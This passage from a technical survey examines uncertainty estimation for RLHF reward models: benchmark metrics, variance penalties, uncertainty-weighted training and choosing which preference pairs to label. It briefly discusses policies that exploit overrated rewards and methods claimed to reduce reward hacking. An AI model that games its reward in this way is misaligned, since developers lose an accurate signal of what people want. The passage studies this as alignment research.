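The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* counts every pair twice, once in each order. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair then has an ECE of zero, even though it has learned nothing. A low ECE is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

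The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared difference between the prediction and the label, with the label recorded as 1 or 0. For one pair its expected value is

(prediction − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the model's error and the second is the label noise, and we can estimate only their sum from single labels. Fang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, one on annotators' vote shares and one on majority votes, and tested them on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human choices. The vote-share model had a Brier score of 0.236 and the majority-vote model 0.295. Always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, so the majority-vote model was badly overconfident. But a score of 0.236 could come from excellent predictions on divisive pairs or poor predictions on pairs that people agree about.

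Two labels per pair can test whether a model correctly separates label noise from its own uncertainty. If five ensemble members predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, two labellers should disagree about 24% of the time. If all five predict 0.5, they should disagree 50% of the time. The test groups pairs with similar sets of predictions and counts how often the two labellers actually disagreed. With only one label per pair, both groups would show an even split.

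Ahdritz and colleagues' version of this check uses k labels per pair and can evaluate any ensemble or Bayesian model, even one built on wrong assumptions. As k grows, it approaches a check of the full distribution of preference probabilities, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Their experiments used images, so running this kind of check on preference data would be useful.

### The RewardUQ benchmark

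*RewardUQ* relies on single labels. It compares ensembles of 20 small heads, ensembles of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian last layer. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap.

The benchmark's basic measure of accuracy is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Its ranking score also rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

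RS = CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT).

Here T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 60 of them confidently, and makes 5 of its 20 mistakes confidently. With α = 0.2, the benchmark's choice, its score is 60/84 − 5/36, or about 0.58. If the same model had intervals of zero width, it would be confident about everything and score 0.40. At α = 0 the score does not depend on the win rate, so a model that is usually wrong can score the same as one that is usually right. At α = 1 a model without intervals scores twice its win rate minus one.

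The benchmark also measures calibration for the bounds on each preference probability. The expected bound calibration error is the average amount by which the lower bounds exceed the observed shares in their bins. Upper bounds need no separate check, because the upper bound for A over B is one minus the lower bound for B over A. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would give zero calibration error, but they would also give a ranking score of zero, because intervals that wide always overlap.

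The team started from Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The team trained each method on UltraFeedback, the Skywork preference data and the Tulu 3 preference data, and tested it on RewardBench. They ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because larger ones needed too much compute.

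The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the small heads both rely on a frozen language model, and they improved a great deal when that model had already learned to predict preferences. When they started from the general-purpose Qwen 3, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which also adapt the language model itself. Since most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, the team concludes that those studies could have had better results with a different starting model.

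Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the team attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with ECE generally below 0.1 and bound error generally below 0.04. But bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the largest Qwen 3 model.

Part of the difference between methods may come from β, the factor that scales the intervals. The team set it to 2 for the small heads and dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian layer, and left it out of the search for good settings, although wider intervals directly reduce the number of confident predictions. The team also chose not to test the methods in policy training, where many other factors affect the result, and acknowledges that its ranking score may not reflect every practical use. The three training sets differ in source as well as size, so comparing them can't replace a test with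 growing samples of the same data.

*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether an uncertainty score follows disagreement between people. It leaves out models that predict a width, and its metrics treat each recorded preference as the right answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and a model has learned the matching reward gap of 0.4 almost exactly, with narrow intervals that make it confident A is better. If the benchmark recorded one person's choice, the ranking score would count a confident mistake 40% of the time. RewardBench largely avoids this problem because its pairs are meant to have one clearly better answer, but that also means it contains little disagreement to test a score against.

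## Using the estimate in training and data collection

Developers use uncertainty scores to decide how much reward to subtract during policy training, which pairs to send to labellers and when to pay for a stronger judge. The right decision often depends on whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement between people or from a lack of training data. If a score mixes the two, a developer may permanently penalise an answer because people disagree about it, or buy many labels that barely improve the reward model.

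### Where the penalty comes from

Coste and colleagues tried three ways of turning an ensemble's rewards into one number: the mean, the lowest member's reward, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three from a single formula.

Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. Imagine an opponent who wants the reward to be low and can replace p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β·KL(Q ‖ p). The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

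r̃ = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β·KL(Q ‖ p)].

To find it, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r)e^(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this definition shows that, for every Q,

average of r under Q + β·KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log Z + β·KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The last term is never negative and equals zero only when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

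r̃ = −β log(average of e^(−r/β) under p).

If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule, with the multiple fixed at 1/(2β). The other two rules are limiting cases. When β is very large, the opponent stays close to p, and r̃ approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent can move almost freely, and r̃ approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble. For simplicity, the paper sets β to the weight of the KL penalty in the policy's objective, so developers have one fewer setting to tune, but the two numbers could differ.

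The variance rule is exact only for normal distributions. If eight members of a ten-member ensemble give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2, the mean is 1.2.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.64 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest reward from any ensemble member. The paper still recommends the rule for small ensembles, because a single low reward can dominate the exact formula and a few members give little information about the shape of the distribution.

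The penalty follows from deciding to guard against the worst case, so the derivation doesn't prove that developers should penalise uncertainty. Without the opponent, a Bayesian calculation in the same paper gives the opposite sign, μ + σ²/(2β), so that uncertainty raises the effective reward. The paper, which contains no experiments, also says the variance helps only if it tracks "true epistemic uncertainty". But the formula can be applied to any distribution, and the paper proposes it for distributional reward models in general, including PURM, whose widths are supposed to represent label noise as well.

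### The same penalty for two different problems

Suppose that β is 0.5 and that two responses each have a mean reward of 2 and a variance of 1. Thousands of people have judged responses like the first, and they disagree. The second resembles almost nothing in the training data.

| | Divisive response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Variance now | 1 | 1 |
| Effective reward now | 1 | 1 |
| Variance after many more labels | 1 | 0.1 |
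| Effective reward after many more labels | 1 | 1.9 |

Both rewards fall by 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1. More labels remove most of the penalty on the unfamiliar response, assuming its mean stays at 2, but they can't remove the penalty on the divisive one, because people will go on disagreeing. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, so does the best policy before the new labels. Afterward, it gives the unfamiliar response about six times as often as the divisive one.

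The permanent penalty can also change which answer users see more often. Suppose a plain third response has a reward of 1.5 and no variance. Without the penalty, the best policy gives the divisive response 2.7 times as often as the plain one. The penalty reverses that ratio, however much data the developer collects.

The two penalties also have different justifications. A policy in training tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 unfamiliar responses all have a true reward of 0 and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.5, so the policy will prefer that response to a well-studied one with a reward of 1. At β = 0.25 the penalty is 2, which lowers the highest estimate to about 0.5 and reverses the choice. Disagreement alone doesn't cause this problem, because if the model accurately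 estimates a divisive response's mean reward, the policy has no overestimate to exploit.

### Whether to penalise disagreement

A developer may still want to avoid answers that divide people. A chatbot that gives everyone the same reply will regularly upset some users if it chooses divisive ones, and the harm of offending one user may outweigh the benefit of delighting another. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that risk aversion reduced how often their reward models preferred harmful answers, when they ranked answers by the low end of each distribution.

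The main argument against a variance penalty is that disagreement between users doesn't affect average reward. If a policy gives each response with probability π, the average reward across users is the sum over responses of π times the mean reward, which doesn't include the variance. Subtracting a variance penalty can therefore only move the policy away from the answers that people like most on average. It favours bland replies and marks an answer down for strong approval from a minority.

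Two invented answers show how this happens. In each case the mean reward is 1.4, the variance is 1.44 and β is 0.5.

| Rewards that people give | Variance rule | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from 90%, 5 from 10% | −0.04 | 1.05 |
| 1.8 from 90%, −2.2 from 10% | −0.04 | −1.05 |

Everyone rates the answer in the top row at least 1, yet the variance rule ranks it below an answer that everyone rates 0.5. The exact formula treats a minority who love an answer differently from a minority who hate it. Developers who want to protect people from answers they would hate should therefore penalise the low end of the distribution instead of its variance. That requires a model that learns the shape of the distribution, which ordinary preference pairs don't determine.

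The chatbot could also personalise its replies. If it can ask a grieving user whether they want a religious reply, it can give both groups the answer they prefer. A penalty would only have discouraged the policy from learning either answer.

### Policy training with PURM

In the later version of their paper, Sun and colleagues tested their penalty by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, with PPO on prompts from HH. During training, each response received the reward μ − 10u, where u is the overlap score. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was better, with the order randomised.

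The table gives each policy's highest win rate against GPT-4o and the training step at which it was reached. Before training, the win rate was 14.6%.

| Reward used in training | Peak step | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble of five, lowest reward | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble of five, mean minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
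| Multi-head model | 832 | 40.7% |
| Model trained on extra pairs | 576 | 49.2% |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM peaked 5.6 points above the Bradley–Terry model and 4.4 points above the best ensemble rule. When Sun and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0, PURM performed about as well as the Bradley–Terry model. With a weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Penalising σ instead of the overlap score gave worse results, as did drawing each reward at random from its distribution. The gain therefore seems to come from the penalty.

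The size of the gain is uncertain because the reported results include no repeated training runs or error bars. All the peak steps are multiples of 64, which suggests that the team evaluated each policy every 64 steps. If so, PURM peaked only one evaluation later than the ensembles. Choosing the highest of many evaluations also inflates each figure somewhat. The team tuned the methods unevenly, comparing several penalty weights for PURM but taking the ensemble's weight of 0.5 from earlier work. The derivation above gives that value only at β = 1.

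Even a reliable gain in win rate wouldn't show that PURM had captured the noise in the preference data, because many kinds of penalty could slow a policy's drift towards bad answers. The judge was also a single language model, so the results don't show whether the policy avoided answers that people disagree about.

The overlap score's link to noise is even weaker during training, because the team compared each response with up to a million others that the policy produced earlier in the same run. The score therefore doesn't measure how far a response is from the preference data. A response with a mistakenly high reward also has a low overlap score, as explained earlier, so it avoids most of the penalty. The penalty may also be small. If overlaps during training were near the 0.031 that the April version gave for ordinary chat, a weight of 10 would subtract only about 0.3 from a typical reward.

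A policy trained with the constant-width control described earlier would show whether the learned widths matter. If that policy also reached 54.7%, the learned widths contributed nothing to the gain.

### Changing how strongly the policy responds

Instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, a developer can limit how far uncertain rewards move the policy. Banerjee and colleagues do this with the training rule mentioned earlier, which multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward:

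r − σ² log(π/π_ref).

They trained 80 policies with this objective and 80 with the ordinary one for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. One combination used GPT-2 and took the variance from an ensemble of ten reward models. A larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, gave the two groups of policies similar average scores (0.34 and 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance). But only 5% of the variance-aware policies scored below the reference policy, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The repeated training makes this stronger evidence than a single run, although GPT-2 is a small and old model.

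In the other six combinations, the variance came from the range of scores that a language model predicted a diverse population would give each text. The variance-aware policies again fell below the reference less often. The largest drop was from 36% to 7% and the smallest from 48% to 41%, while the average reward again hardly changed. When the team narrowed the scoring scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the variances differed less between texts and the benefit shrank.

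These six results don't show that developers should avoid divisive answers. During training, the reward for each text was a random draw from its range, while the evaluation used the midpoint. Disagreement therefore added noise to the training signal, and the variance-aware objective reduced the influence of the noisiest rewards. A developer who knew the ranges could have removed that noise without any penalty by training on the midpoints.

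*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This result, the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. One mistaken reward can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8 and a long, repetitive one gets 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. Training then discourages the good answer, whose advantage is −0.15, and encourages the repetitive one, whose advantage is +1.66.

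Their reward model predicts quantiles of a response's score, from which they build an interval intended to contain 90% of the scores people would give. They adjust the intervals on held-out data, a technique called conformal prediction, and treat wide intervals as noisy measurements. They multiply each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of the response),

where the signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. If the signal variance is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 12 keeps 25%.

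An interval of this kind mainly measures how much scores vary among responses that the model represents similarly. Even with plenty of data, it stays wide on a response that people disagree about, so the method would keep reducing that response's influence. It may not widen on an unfamiliar response, because the guarantee holds only for data like the held-out set. A policy often moves away from such data during training, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge could make the intervals less reliable.

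The conversion from widths to variances also appears to contain an error. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the full width by 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large. That could reduce the estimated signal to almost nothing in groups where the rewards are informative.

The abstract claims that the method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the reported experiments only test how well the model predicts scores. They measured how much of the variation in scores the model explained on the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty. The model explained 54.3% on HelpSteer, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative, and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 95.5%. The limitations section leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

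### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer buying labels has reason to choose pairs with high epistemic uncertainty and skip those with high aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a developer can afford labels for 2,000 of 10,000 candidate pairs. On 3,000 of the candidates, people split evenly and every ensemble member predicts 0.5. On another 1,000, the members predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 because the pairs are unfamiliar. The remaining pairs are easy. The average prediction is 0.5 on both the disputed and the unfamiliar pairs, so both have a total entropy of 1 bit. Choosing by total entropy would use about 1,500 of the 2,000 labels on the disputed pairs.

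Those labels would teach the model very little. One more label on a kind of comparison reduces the standard error of the reward gap by 0.05% if the model has already learned from 1,000 such labels, and by about 5% if it has learned from only ten. The mutual information described earlier is a better criterion. It is 0 for the disputed pairs and 0.42 bits for the unfamiliar ones, so the developer would label all 1,000 unfamiliar pairs first.

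*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compares choosing images to label by epistemic uncertainty with choosing them by total entropy, in a setup where the exact epistemic uncertainty of each image is known. With the same number of labels, choosing by epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy. Exact uncertainties aren't available for reward models, so these figures show what a very good estimate could achieve.

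The criterion has been less successful with real estimates. Gleave and Irving found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute failures like this partly to redundancy. Developers have to buy labels in large batches, and the pairs with the highest mutual information are often near-duplicates. Labelling one of them would make the model much less uncertain about the others, but the developer has already paid for them all.

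Their method adds a second score, which is higher for prompts that lie far from others in the language model's internal representation and lower for prompts with many already selected neighbours. They trained ensembles of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, using people's choices between summaries. To reach the same quality of prediction, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which differed from the training data. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds. The reduction on Reddit posts was similar with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

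Selecting by mutual information alone again did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, though it did help on the news articles. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch it chose were distinct, compared with nearly all under the new method. Removing label noise from the score was therefore not enough, and much of the gain came from more varied prompts. However, the added score could favour nonsensical prompts if the language model represents them as far apart. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the preference models predicted labels, and left their use in policy training to later work.

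*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) follows the same approach. Its reward model represents a distribution over reward functions, and it uses the model's epistemic uncertainty to decide which preference data to generate. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) questions the benefit of such selection. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares random selection with a method that finds cases where the policy is uncertain and then filters them by reward gap, on the same budget. When the policy itself generates the candidate pairs, they are already varied and relevant, which leaves less for selection to improve.

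Some methods that *RewardUQ* lists also add a bonus to uncertain rewards during policy training, so that the policy explores and produces informative responses to label. Labels remove the bonus for epistemic uncertainty, but a bonus for aleatoric uncertainty would keep encouraging divisive answers however many labels are collected.

### When to relabel, drop or ask a stronger judge

When a developer doesn't know why a reward model is uncertain about a group of pairs, collecting second labels on a small sample can help. Suppose the model predicts a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 on 20,000 pairs that each have one label. The developer asks a different person to relabel 500 of them. If the two labels disagree about half the time, people are divided or indifferent, and more anonymous labels won't help much. If they disagree only 15% of the time, most people agree and the model has failed to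 learn what they agree on. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the disagreement rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, so the two cases are easy to distinguish.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, gives a similar rule for whole datasets. Collecting more labelled examples is better when epistemic uncertainty dominates, while recording more facts about each example is better when aleatoric uncertainty dominates and there are promising facts to record. For preference data, those facts are the hidden context.

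The table applies this reasoning to single pairs.

| What the developer observes | What to do |
|---|---|
| The ensemble members disagree, and the training data has few similar pairs | Buy labels from several people, or ask a stronger judge |
| The members agree on a gap near zero, and repeated labels are split | Keep the split labels and record who chose what |
| The members agree on a large gap, and the only label contradicts it | Get one or two more labels |
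| The same labeller contradicts themselves on nearly identical pairs | Consider dropping that person's labels |

Dropping a pair because people disagree about it can make the reward model worse. The split labels keep the reward gap between the two responses near zero. Without them, the model has to estimate the gap from other pairs, and a policy trained with a weak KL penalty will exploit even a modest error.

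Stronger judges are most useful on unfamiliar pairs. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a system that sends only those pairs to a slower and more capable language model. Their reward model reads both responses together and returns one number for the pair, which avoids the arbitrary zero point of single rewards. It computes

p = g/u, where u = √(1 + λ × variance).

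Here g is the predicted reward gap, which Xu and colleagues treat as the aleatoric part, and λ is a scaling factor. The variance is larger for pairs unlike those in the training set, which makes u the epistemic part. The system calls the judge when u exceeds a threshold, regardless of g, because a judge may add little on pairs that people inherently disagree about.

The model was trained on 6,766 pairs from a version of HelpSteer2, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, served as the judge. The system was compared with one that sent the judge the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

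| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Sending every pair to the judge gave 92.3% accuracy on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose models that favour style over content. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, but the system still reached 89.2% on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

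The gains in policy training were smaller. When the system sent about 18% of comparisons to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Random selection gave 28.5%, and using no judge gave 28.1%. The reported results include no error bars, and differences this small could be due to chance.

The experiments show that u identifies pairs on which the reward model makes mistakes. They don't show that separating u from g helps, because they compared selection by u with random selection, not with selection by total uncertainty. Both benchmarks also have a correct answer for every pair, so neither tests what happens on disputed pairs, where the judge could do harm. The system treats the judge's verdict as almost certain unless the judge declares a tie, in which case it uses a probability of one half. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that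 language-model judges usually declare a winner even on pairs that divide annotators, so sending such pairs to a judge would often replace an accurate reward gap near zero with a confident verdict that about half of users would reject.
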